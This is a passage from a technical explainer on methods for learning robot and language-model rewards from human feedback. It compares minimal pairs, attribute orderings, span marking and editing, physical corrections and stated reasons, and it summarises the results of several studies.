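The software keeps track of which preferences are still plausible, given the person's answers so far. To prepare a question, it picks several different plausible preferences, such as hating grass or caring only about speed, and works out the best route for each. It then selects the pair of routes whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. It repeats this in different environments to find the one that gives the most informative pair.

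Changing the environment can separate attributes that otherwise occur together. If the quickest route crosses both grass and asphalt, a person who rejects it could dislike either. Replacing the grass with gravel in the simulator lets someone ask about asphalt without grass. A builder could similarly put the walking robot on carpet to make its steps quieter without slowing its feet. But longer steps at the same rhythm would still make it walk faster on any floor.

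Twenty-five people tried the system and two alternatives, answering six questions per task with each. One alternative chose from random routes in random environments, and the other varied the route that seemed best so far. The table gives the median results. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is perfect.

| | CRED | Random routes and environments | Variations on the best route |
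|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that they would know the right answer. People with their own, vaguer preferences might find the questions harder. In the coffee task, the advantage over random routes was not statistically significant.

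Random routes were competitive with CRED in simulations of the delivery task, but real people found them harder to compare. Tests with simulated users can miss this problem because simulated users can calculate the value of a confusing route as easily as that of a simple one.

CRED looks for informative pairs, which need not be minimal. Two routes that suit different preferences will often differ in length, surface and direction at once. A builder could change the search's goal, for example to find pairs that differ in softness within set limits and as little as possible in everything else. This would require a measurement for each attribute. No one checks the pairs in CRED before they become questions, although a person could.

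### When the software's proposal sways the checker

One objection to all of these methods is that the software makes a decision that was supposed to be left to people. Yu and Grauman's checkers never chose the size of a change, because the formula had already set it at two standard deviations. People who see only finished proposals may also come to regard the size of the proposed changes as normal. Psychologists call this anchoring, which is unrelated to the anchor in a minimal pair.

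Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, looked for this effect in video labelling. Eighteen volunteers marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style videos, described each event and classified it as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with software suggestions, which they could accept, adjust, relabel, split, merge or delete.

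Suggestions reduced the average time per video by 23 per cent, from 190 to 146 seconds. The volunteers left 24 per cent of the suggested segments unchanged and deleted none. They moved the start or end of 65 per cent, relabelled 50 per cent, and split or merged 57 per cent. Many segments received more than one kind of edit.

Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the volunteers were not accepting the suggestions passively, but that subtler anchoring remains possible. The volunteers moved the suggested start and end times by only a little over a second on average, and even someone who edits a suggestion heavily may never ask whether it should be there. But the software may have suggested only events that deserved a label, leaving nothing to delete.

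Suggestions also brought people's timings closer together. The spread in where they put the end of an event fell from 2.10 to 1.21, and the spread for the start fell from 1.10 to 0.80. The variety of their descriptions hardly changed, and they differed more in how many segments they marked. Closer agreement on timing may be an improvement if people had previously differed by accident, but it is less welcome if they had good reasons to see the event differently. The study's 18 volunteers are too few to rule out small shifts in how people interpreted the videos.

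Judgements about the limits of a minimal change may be more vulnerable to anchoring than these labels were. The volunteers could move a boundary that looked wrong, but a checker who can only approve or reject a softer walk cannot record that the change should have been half as large. The clip also has no visible event to mark where "a little softer" ends.

People who build pairs by hand also have limits of their own, and they seldom write them down. A step size fixed in software is at least explicit, and a team can change it for every pair at once, but an error in it also affects every pair.

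With a slider instead of two buttons, checkers could correct the size of a change, although their corrections might still stay close to the software's proposal. To measure how much the proposals influence checkers, a team could show one group changes of 0.05 to 0.15 on a softness scale from 0 to 1, and another group changes of 0.10 to 0.30. Both groups would also judge the same clip with a change of 0.12. If they approve that clip at different rates, the other proposals have shifted their idea of what is minimal. With 100 people in each group, the test could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points or more.

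## Asking for orderings instead of minimal pairs

Making minimal pairs always requires somebody to decide how small a change must be to count as minimal, but comparing two behaviours on an attribute doesn't require this decision. An annotator who watches two walks and picks the softer one gives a usable answer whether the walks are nearly alike or completely different, even if they also differ in stride and pace. RBA-Global, the other method that Guan and colleagues proposed, trains a reward model on such answers.

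### From orderings to scores

The builder orders clips by one attribute at a time, for example from the harshest walk to the softest, or just compares them in pairs. Software then fits the kind of ranking function described earlier, which gives softer clips higher scores.

The scores give distances between clips, which an ordering alone does not. If the people labelling the clips sometimes make mistakes, these distances reflect how often they agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two clips that people order the same way 75 per cent of the time score about 1.1 points apart. The builder can therefore estimate the smallest noticeable change without having to judge one.

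If the labels contain no mistakes, as when a program reads foot speeds from a simulator, training can keep widening the gaps between scores for as long as it runs. The size of the gaps then depends on the software's settings, such as the limits of −20 and 20 that Guan and colleagues set on every score.

They also tried working without labels. Software that looked for patterns in the clips could group similar-looking walks or lane changes, but it missed subtle differences and didn't put the clips in any meaningful order.

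### From scores to a reward

Once every clip has a score for each attribute, the second step needs no more human labels. The software draws three clips at random and treats the first one's list of scores as the target, v. It then labels clip A as better than clip B if

distance from A to v < distance from B to v − ξ

where distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of scores and ξ is a small margin. If neither clip is closer by more than the margin, the pair gets no label. For example, suppose the target has a softness of 5 and a step size of 2. A clip with scores of 6 and 2 is 1 point away and a clip with scores of 5 and 5 is 3 points away, so the first one wins. The reward model takes the target as an input and learns to score clips in line with these labels.

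This still involves a judgement about off-target changes, although nobody makes it deliberately. A walk that is 1 point too soft counts the same as one whose steps are 1 point too long. If the scores come from human comparisons, a point is at least about equally noticeable in both attributes, but if they come from a simulator, treating the points as equal is arbitrary. Attributes that aren't on the list have no weight, so a walk with the right softness and step size could win even if it had a limp.

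### Finding the right walk by halving

The owner never sees the scores. The robot shows a walk from the middle of the range, the owner asks for more or less of an attribute, and the software discards the half of the range that the answer rules out. This is a binary search. Suppose the softness scores in the dataset run from −16 to 16, and the walk the owner wants would score 5:

| Round | Range still possible | Softness shown | Change from last walk | Owner's answer |
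|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 to 16 | 0 | – | Softer |
| 2 | 0 to 16 | 8 | +8 | Less soft |
| 3 | 0 to 8 | 4 | −4 | Softer |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 6 | +2 | Less soft |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 5 | −1 | Accepts |

The changes are 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. The builder did not choose them and affects them only through the harshest and softest clips in the dataset, which set the ends of the range. The target for step size stays the same unless the owner asks to change that too.

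The drawback is that the early steps are large. If an owner says "softer" in round 1, the next walk jumps by a quarter of the whole range, even if the first walk was almost right.

The search also never goes back to a half it has discarded. If the owner mistakenly answers "less soft" in round 3, the remaining range is 0 to 4, and the robot can't get closer than 4. The final error is then the 1-point difference the owner failed to notice, which may not matter much. But pressing the wrong button in round 1 would leave the owner with a walk at 0 or below, and a later change of mind could do the same.

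### Where RBA-Global gets stuck

Adding posture to RBA-Global's fixed list of attributes means collecting new orderings and then retraining the reward model with a longer list of inputs.

The reward model is also harder to train than the ranking function, because it has to learn a different order for every possible target rather than a single order for softness. Guan and colleagues found that most of the problems came from the reward model. The ranking function's scores tracked the simulator's measurements even for extreme behaviour, but the reward model sometimes failed to produce behaviour that matched the target.

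In one trial, the software raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not get longer. Asking again would not have helped much, because a binary search that has just moved up by 0.11 can rise by at most another 0.11. The margin in the training labels, ξ, may also have contributed. Moving the target by 0.11 changes the gap between two clips' distances by at most 0.22, which can't reverse any label if ξ is 0.11 or more.

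Software could detect this failure before the owner does by scoring the new walk with the ranking function and checking whether the score has changed. It could then notify the owner that the robot has reached its limit, or try a larger change.

### Orderings from real people

All the feedback in those experiments was simulated. For AlignDiff, Dong and colleagues recruited 100 crowd workers and collected 4,000 labels for each of three simulated robots. The workers watched pairs of clips lasting about three seconds. For each attribute, they chose the clip that showed more of it or answered "equal".

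Three of the workers later labelled the same 100 pairs of clips of a two-legged walker. The table shows how often all three gave the same answer.

| Attribute | All answers | Leaving out "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
| Preference for one leg | 79% | 97% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% |
| "Humanness" | 72% | 86% |

The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether there was a visible difference, and much less about which clip had more of the attribute. The main set of labels shows the same pattern. Its speed labels matched the simulator's measurements 86 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent without the "equal" answers. If every "equal" counted as a mismatch in the 86 per cent figure, about 12 per cent of the speed labels were "equal".

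This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid minimal pairs, because when people can't order a pair, the builder loses one label and doesn't have to replace the pair. But three volunteers are a small sample. The pairs also came from a varied dataset, so many of the differences were probably large. The figures don't show how well people agree about small ones.

Some questions also combined more than one attribute. The instructions defined stride as the maximum distance between the feet, but workers had to mark a robot as weaker if it was falling, shaking or standing unsteadily. A robot that collapsed with its legs wide apart would therefore get a low mark for stride. These labels may produce a more useful robot, but a model trained on them learns a mixture of stride length and stability.

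Abstract attributes also needed more labels. With 800 training labels, the scoring model correctly predicted 79 per cent of new answers about humanness, and with 3,200 it predicted 88 per cent. For the other four attributes, the extra labels made almost no difference.

#### How AlignDiff uses the scores

Dong and colleagues criticise RBA-Global for building its scores from separate moments. Some attributes, such as a preference for one leg, show only over several steps, so their scoring model takes the whole clip as input. They use its scores, from 0 to 1, to train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a movement plan with the requested attributes. The robot generates several plans and follows the one whose scores are closest to the request. It doesn't need retraining when the user's request changes.

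Users can also mark attributes as irrelevant, and the software then ignores them when it compares plans. For example, an owner who wants softer steps and doesn't care about stride can let the stride change, while another can keep it fixed. RBA-Global has no equivalent setting.

In the ordering test described earlier, 424 people judged sets of three clips. Averaged over the three robots, they ordered AlignDiff's clips correctly 85 per cent of the time with human labels and 74 per cent with scripted ones. Random guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. The best alternative reached 25 per cent with human labels and 38 per cent with scripted ones. The alternatives included the team's own improved version of RBA-Global. Since every method used the same scoring model, the comparison shows that AlignDiff's robots acted on the scores better, but it can't show whether orderings make better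 labels than minimal pairs.

AlignDiff also accepts typed requests, but unlike a binary search, it doesn't use earlier requests to narrow the range. "Faster" always moves the target speed halfway to 1, and "slower" moves it halfway to 0. Suppose a user starts at 0.50 and wants 0.80. Two requests for "faster" bring the robot to 0.75 and then 0.88. "Slower" then drops it to 0.44, and two more requests for "faster" bring it to 0.72 and 0.86. If the user keeps answering honestly, the robot will keep cycling through roughly 0.43, 0.71 and 0.86. Remembering which speeds the user has already rejected would solve the problem.

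#### Attribute feedback in Uni-RLHF

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a general platform for collecting human feedback, built by a team that included several AlignDiff researchers. In its "attribute feedback" format, annotators compare two clips separately on each attribute, again with an "equal" option. The team collected 4,000 such comparisons for a simulated walker, using the same five attributes as AlignDiff. As in RBA-Global, software turned the resulting scores into labels based on closeness to a target. The trained walker could then change its speed and height on request mid-run.

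When the team asked this robot for more speed, a longer stride or a taller posture, they also set the target for humanness to its maximum. This offers some protection against changes that nobody thought to list, such as a limp or a twitch, because annotators can mark them down as less human. But people in the AlignDiff study agreed less about humanness than about any other attribute.

Yuan and colleagues checked it by showing five people three clips meant to have low, medium and high humanness. All five picked the intended clip as the most human, and four picked the intended clip as the least human. This is a good result for an abstract quality, but a test with five people and three clips is not very precise.

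The platform also includes checks on the annotators. In a driving task, where people chose the better of two clips, the team gave them worked examples and discarded labels from anyone who did badly on a set labelled by experts. Agreement with the experts reached 98 per cent. The team didn't report the same test for attribute feedback.

### Later work on text and robots

*VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) applies much the same idea as RBA-Global's second step to a language model. The target is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for how positive a reply should sound and one for how excited. A scoring model rates several replies to the same prompt. The reply closer to the target becomes the preferred one if it is closer by more than a set margin. The language model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. The scoring model learned from people's ratings of individual sentences, so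 the method uses no human orderings.

The average distance from the target fell from 0.138, when the model simply received the numbers as an instruction, to 0.092. Removing the margin raised it slightly, to 0.097. But the margin made results worse for the smallest of the three models tested, probably because it left too few pairs.

The replies also became less relevant to the prompt. An AI judge rated their relevance at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.68 for the instructed model. Relevance wasn't part of the target, so a reply could win a comparison by having the right mood even if it was off topic.

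Other recent systems also do without human orderings, and differ in what sets the size of a step:

- *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes seven-point controls for 35 attributes of text, such as formality. Level 4 leaves the model as it is, and each level above or below it adds the same amount of adjustment inside the model. The developer has therefore chosen the step size again.
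- *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) uses formulas to measure qualities such as speed, then sorts a robot's successful attempts into equally full bins. A step between bins is small where attempts are plentiful and large where they are rare. Because the software recalculates the bins as it collects new attempts, the fastest level can come to mean a higher speed than it did before.

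In *MAPL* (2026), a language model replaces the annotators. It compares clips of a four-legged robot on one quality at a time, such as smoothness, using measurements such as how often a foot slips, and it can judge two clips equally good. This is inexpensive, but it only works for qualities that the measurements capture, and softness as heard from the next room may not be one of them.

### Are orderings easier to give?

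Researchers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect comparisons to be easier for people and to produce more agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of chatbot replies. Each student rated individual replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared replies in pairs, choosing the better one or saying that neither was better. Two students judged each pair.

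To compare the two formats, the researchers worked out which reply each student's ratings favoured. Agreement between students, corrected for chance, was about the same for ratings (0.38) and direct choices (0.40), where 1 would be perfect. The researchers found no evidence that choosing was easier or less ambiguous than rating.

The format affected the answers. A student's ratings matched their direct choices only 60 per cent of the time, and most pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did not in the other. A builder therefore can't use ratings to find the clips that people will struggle to compare.

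This study leaves the case for attribute comparisons largely open. The students judged overall quality, which Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left undefined, so one student might have valued safety and another helpfulness. Naming an attribute removes much of that freedom, which may be why AlignDiff's workers agreed so often about speed. The study also used text, didn't measure how long judgements took and didn't train a model on the two sets of labels. Comparisons might well beat ratings for softness, since it is hard to know what 3 out of 5 means for a footstep, but the study didn't test this.

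It is unclear whether ordering clips takes less work than finding minimal pairs. Guan and colleagues report that RBA-Global needed about 200 clips "and the orderings among them" to learn two attributes, while RBA-Local needed about 200 minimal pairs, but they warn that these numbers are not directly comparable. Ranking 200 clips completely by comparing two at a time takes at least about 1,250 comparisons in the worst case, or 2,500 for two attributes. At four seconds each, which was typical for the preference comparisons of Christiano and colleagues, 2,500 comparisons would take nearly three hours.

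A partial ordering may be enough. When Dong and colleagues trained AlignDiff on scripted labels for a one-legged robot, 2,000 labels worked almost as well as 10,000, and performance fell by about 16 per cent with 500. At the *MotionFix* rejection rate, finding 200 minimal pairs would take checking about 525 candidates. The number of judgements could be similar, but an annotator only has to judge one attribute for each comparison, rather than apply all three tests to each candidate pair.

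## Asking people to mark, correct or explain

When people order clips, the builder doesn't have to decide what counts as minimal, but each answer shows only which of two behaviours has more of an attribute. People can often give more information by marking what is wrong with a single behaviour, correcting it themselves, or explaining why they chose one behaviour over another. Software can then work out the contrast that a minimal pair would have shown.

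### Marking the parts of a reply

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight the passages they liked and disliked in a chatbot's replies. Each annotator saw a demanding question, a source document such as a news article, and two long replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. The annotators ticked reasons for each highlight from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It credits the wrong source for a claim", and also chose the better reply.

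On average, annotators marked 4.7 disliked passages per reply and only 0.5 liked ones. The same language model then repaired the disliked passages from left to right, one per step. If a reply had three, the result would be a chain of four versions:

original → first passage repaired → first two repaired → all three repaired

Training treats each version as better than the one before it, so this chain provides three pairs. In total, 277 annotated replies produced 1,303 pairs.

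The team trained the language model on these pairs and on several alternatives. Four people then compared the trained models' replies to 40 new prompts, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 1383 |
| Fully repaired replies, without pairs | – | 1377 |
| Ordinary choices between two replies | 277 | 1465 |
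| Original and first repair | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and fully repaired reply | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the last method's 169-point lead over ordinary choices means it would win about 73 per cent of comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small.

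The ratings of 1612 and 1620 are more relevant to minimal pairs. Both models learned from 277 pairs, but each pair in one set contained a single repair, while each pair in the other contained all the repairs at once. The difference in ratings is negligible, and an automated judge ranked the two models in the opposite order. The benefit over ordinary choices therefore seems to come from learning from repaired replies, not from keeping each change small.

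This method removes the need to build pairs by hand. Annotators mark only faults they have noticed, but nobody checks that the repair is noticeable. The size of each change depends on the language model, which is instructed to address one passage at a time and keep the length similar, but is allowed to revise the surrounding text. Software checks the edit distance and rejects chains that combine several edits in one step, but this is only a rough test for off-target changes.

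Training also relies on every step being an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues doubt that every step is, because a half-repaired reply may be inconsistent in style or purpose. Direct preference optimisation sometimes failed badly on these pairs, as it has with other small edits, so they used a version of anchored preference optimisation instead.

Annotators agreed moderately about which reply was better (a kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all about exactly which passages to mark and why. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, since nobody had to mark every fault and someone could dislike a passage without marking it.

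### Letting writers make the repairs

Annotators who edit a text themselves don't need software to interpret their complaints. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired people with formal training in creative writing to edit paragraphs by three language models. Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers grouped the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, which 18 writers then used when making 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs.

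Awkward wording accounted for 28 per cent of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20 per cent, unnecessary explanation for 18 per cent and clichés for 17 per cent. The other categories were purple prose (overly ornate writing), lack of detail and inconsistent tenses.

Writers could change as much as they liked. To illustrate the method, the researchers use a paragraph about a father and daughter eating at a restaurant amid the "clinking of chopsticks". The edited version drops the chopsticks and adds that the narrator's mother has died. This may be better writing, but a reward model trained on the pair could learn to favour any of several differences between the two versions.

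Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they chose to edit scored 0.57 out of 1, but only 0.23 when the categories they assigned also had to match. Two writers labelled "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché, while the third called it unnecessary explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider both labels reasonable, but a builder who used them to name the attribute that changed would get different answers from different writers for the same phrase.

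Pairing each original with its edited version assumes that the edit improved it. To test this, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs that they had not edited themselves. Three people ranked each set:

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.50 |
| Edited by a language model | 1.99 |
| Original | 2.51 |

The writers' versions came first 65 per cent of the time, so the assumption looks sound on average, though not for every paragraph. The study did not train a model on the pairs.

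For half of its versions, the language model rewrote passages that a writer had marked, and for the other half it found the passages itself. Both kinds had an average rank of 1.99, which suggests that human marks added little. But the model's instructions included examples of writers' edits, and the main study never showed the two kinds side by side, because people in a pilot had found it hard to rank four versions at once. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting passages is harder for a language model than finding them. CH-Wang and colleagues have people mark the passages and software rewrite them, and have not yet tested a version in which software does both.

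Writers who edit by hand make every decision about the change themselves. They have no upper limit on how much they change and don't have to keep to one attribute, because the edited version only has to improve on the original.

### Correcting a robot by hand

A person can correct a robot's movement by pushing it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and its owner pushes the arm down. The push may also tilt the cup, and a robot that treats every effect of the push as intentional will learn to give less weight to keeping the cup upright.

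Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). ("Feature" is the usual word for an attribute in this field.) Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give a fuller derivation. The software first works out what path the person might have wanted, by smoothly bending the planned path in the direction of the push while keeping its start and end fixed. It then adds up each attribute along both paths. The standard rule updates all the weights together:

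new weights = old weights + α × (attributes of bent path − attributes of planned path)

where α controls how quickly the robot learns. The one-at-a-time rule finds the attribute that changed most, in either direction, and updates only its weight. Here is an invented example with α set to 1:

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness of cup |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Change caused by the push | +0.4 | −0.2 |
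| Weight if both update | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weight if only one updates | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An owner who wants to change both attributes has to push at least twice, because the rule allows only one to change at a time.

The researchers compared the two rules in a user study where participants corrected a real robot arm while it worked. According to the abstract in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's news item *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people taught the robot better with the one-at-a-time rule, especially when a task required them to change several attributes.

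The planned path acts as the anchor and the bent path as the changed clip, so nobody has to build a pair. The person still has to notice that something is wrong. A software setting, rather than a person's judgement, determines how far a push bends the path. The judgement about off-target changes is replaced by the assumptions that people mean to correct one attribute at a time and that the largest change is the intended one.

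The way the builder scales the attributes determines which change is largest. If the same tilt counted as −0.5 instead of −0.2, the robot would conclude that the owner meant to tilt the cup. It would lower the weight on uprightness to zero and learn nothing about height.

In the full derivation, changing one weight can affect several attributes of the robot's best path. Losey and colleagues found these effects too hard to calculate while someone is pushing the arm, so their rule assumes that each weight mainly affects its own attribute. That would be a poor assumption for attributes like step length and walking speed, which depend on each other by definition.

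#### Later work on corrections

The person may also be correcting an attribute that isn't on the robot's list. If the list doesn't include distance from a laptop, the robot will mistake a push away from the laptop for a correction to some other attribute. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) has the robot estimate how well its known attributes explain a push, and learn less from pushes they explain badly.

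Other researchers questioned whether a robot should interpret each push separately. A person might lower the arm with one push and straighten the cup with the next, and mean both as a single correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a way to learn from the connections between pushes. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2023) combines the three kinds of teaching in one method that doesn't need a list of attributes in advance.

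### Saying which attributes mattered

When people choose between two behaviours, they can also say what decided the choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a mushroom-picking game. Players said which of two mushrooms was better overall, which was better in each attribute, such as colour or smell, and which attributes mattered. The reward model learned from both the overall and the per-attribute comparisons, with equal weight on each kind.

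The method assumes that any attribute a player doesn't mention made no difference to the choice. Suppose each mushroom has two attributes, and a player prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because the first number measures poison. The software swaps the second numbers and adds a training pair in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). With six attributes and only one mentioned, it can swap the other five in 31 combinations, turning one answer into 32 pairs.

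Each unmentioned attribute favours the chosen mushroom in half of those 32 pairs and the rejected one in the other half, so it can't explain the choices. A minimal pair also rules out those attributes, but does so by holding them fixed. With the 32 pairs, the original mushrooms can differ in every respect and by any amount, so nobody has to judge the size of a change.

People may leave out things that mattered. Suppose an owner prefers one walk to another because it is 3 points better on softness, 2 on posture and 2 on pace, but mentions only softness because that is the biggest advantage. After the software swaps posture and pace between the two walks, the walk labelled better is 3 points ahead on softness but 4 points behind on the rest, so the new label is wrong.

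Peng and colleagues use a cautious form of the assumption. They swap only the values that appear in the pair, because an attribute that made no difference in that pair might matter at other values.

In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one or three of the six attributes affected the true reward. It also learned faster in a flight-booking task that used real people's descriptions, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted the descriptions into lists of relevant attributes.

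The team then recruited 36 people for the mushroom game and assigned 12 to each type of question. Everyone answered 30 questions, and the combined method again produced the most accurate reward models. But the researchers had told participants exactly how to score the mushrooms, so the study shows that people can report reasons they have been given. It didn't test how well people know their own reasons.

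Swapping features is easy when each mushroom is represented by a list of six values, but much harder with two recordings of a robot, because software would have to generate a new clip with one walk's softness and the other's posture. Peng and colleagues expect similar difficulty with text.

### Giving a reason in ordinary language

Hwang and colleagues' method doesn't require a list of attributes or any swapping. In their experiments with cubes, where a standard reward model had confused size with colour, each choice came with a reason such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which the software treats as a direction. The reward model turns each clip into a list of the same length and splits the clip's score into two parts:

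score = part in the direction of the reason + remainder

Training makes the first part predict the choice. The strict version of the method also adds a penalty for any difference between the two clips' remainders:

(remainder of A − remainder of B)²

If the remainders are 3 and 0, the penalty is 9, and training pushes the remainders closer together. This applies the third test for a minimal pair to the reward model rather than to the clips. The clips can differ in other ways, but the model learns to score them as if only the stated attribute had changed.

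The table shows how often each reward model chose the right clip after the researchers swapped the cubes' colours. The third method adapts Peng and colleagues' approach, in which the model also learns to predict which clip better fits the reason.

| Training data | Picking up a cube, trained on two tasks | Average of four tasks | Average of four tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, each task separately | 54.0% | 80.6% | 32.3% |
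| Choices, all tasks together | 60.0% | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Choices and reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues | 62.0% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Choices and reasons, strict version | 82.0% | 87.8% | 98.5% |

Reasons made a large difference when the model learned from images, but added little to the four-task average when it learned directly from the simulator's measurements. The adapted method doesn't swap unmentioned attributes, so this is not a full test of Peng and colleagues' idea.

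A reason alone would not have solved the colour problem. If every larger cube is red, the model can satisfy the training procedure by taking "the cube is larger" to mean that the cube is red. But colour couldn't explain every choice here, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, with the same reason each time. A builder who used this method for "softer steps" would similarly need some pairs in which the softer walk was not also the slower one.

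The strict version is less suitable when clips differ in several ways that matter. Hwang and colleagues also tested two pushing tasks with varied reasons and misleading background colours. After they swapped the backgrounds, the strict version was right 71 and 76 per cent of the time. A looser version, which allows the remainders to differ but favours larger differences in the stated attribute, was right 79 and 90 per cent of the time. A standard model was right 23 and 11 per cent of the time.

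People may not need to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the picking task was 78 per cent, close to the 82 per cent with reasons for all of them. However, software generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments. Real people might give a reason that doesn't match their choice, or mention only one of several reasons. The method relies on people to identify what mattered accurately and completely enough.

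### Asking about what the robot hasn't learned

Instead of waiting for a reason, a robot can ask about a particular attribute. The robot arm in Merker and colleagues' work starts with a few demonstrations and sorts the attributes into three groups. Statistical patterns in the demonstrations reveal which ones the person taught badly, and a language model judges which are irrelevant to the task. The software then adjusts its starting beliefs about how much the person cares about each one:

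| Attribute | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|
| Taught well | Whatever the demonstrations suggested |
| Taught badly | No value more likely than another |
| Irrelevant | Probably close to zero |

Next, it picks the pair of clips whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the badly taught attributes, so the chosen clips tend to differ in those.

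The software also models what the person pays attention to:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−sum of β × w × Δ))

For each attribute, Δ is how much the clips differ on it, w is how much the person cares about it, and β is how much attention they pay to it. When the robot asks someone to focus on one attribute, the software sets β to zero for all the others.

This setting can reverse the meaning of an answer. Suppose clip A keeps the coffee further from people, which is worth 1 point, but brings it closer to a laptop, which costs 2. Someone who considers both will choose A 27 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for someone who considers only the distance from people. If the robot asks about distance from people but the person is still worrying about the laptop and picks B, the robot will take this as evidence that they don't mind hot coffee passing close by.

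The resulting pairs don't have to be minimal. The software assumes that people ignore the laptop, so nothing makes it keep the distance from the laptop the same. Answers are also more predictable when the named attribute differs more, so the search tends to favour larger differences. The person no longer has to judge either limit on the size of the change, but does have to ignore everything except the named attribute, which Dafoe and colleagues' survey experiments suggest is difficult.

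In simulations, adjusting the starting beliefs improved the learned behaviour by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with a standard method for choosing questions. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a task with two badly taught attributes. If the software misclassified an attribute as badly taught, it discarded useful information and started at a disadvantage.

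The 12 participants in the user study did not face that problem, because the researchers gave the software the correct groups. Better starting beliefs improved the learned reward, and combining them with naming the attribute helped more than expected from their separate effects. But participants did not significantly prefer the versions that named the attribute, and one said they liked being the one to balance the attributes.

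### How much extra work people do

Few of these studies compared the effort their method took with that of an alternative. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 455 seconds to mark two replies and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. The researchers suggest that marking added only 9 per cent because people already had to read both replies carefully. They also calculate that marking is over nine times faster per training pair, since it produces about ten pairs instead of one. This overstates the time saved, because training on all 1,303 pairs worked only slightly better than training on 277.

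Professional editing took longer per text. Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers needed about three hours to edit 25 paragraphs of roughly 200 words, or seven minutes per paragraph, and earned $4 for each paragraph. The researchers did not time the writers on a simpler task, so it is unknown how much longer editing takes than choosing.

In Peng and colleagues' study, people who compared the mushrooms attribute by attribute took significantly longer and were more frustrated than people who only chose the better mushroom. People who also described which attributes mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration. This is surprising, since the researchers describe this format as the attribute-by-attribute comparison plus an extra question. Each group had 12 different people, so the result may reflect differences between the people in each group.

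Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those of 12 people from an earlier study, who had taught the robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding, with an average rating of 3.8 compared with 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding physical demand, the ratings were 20.1 and 22.7. In their own study, naming the attribute significantly reduced the workload of answering.
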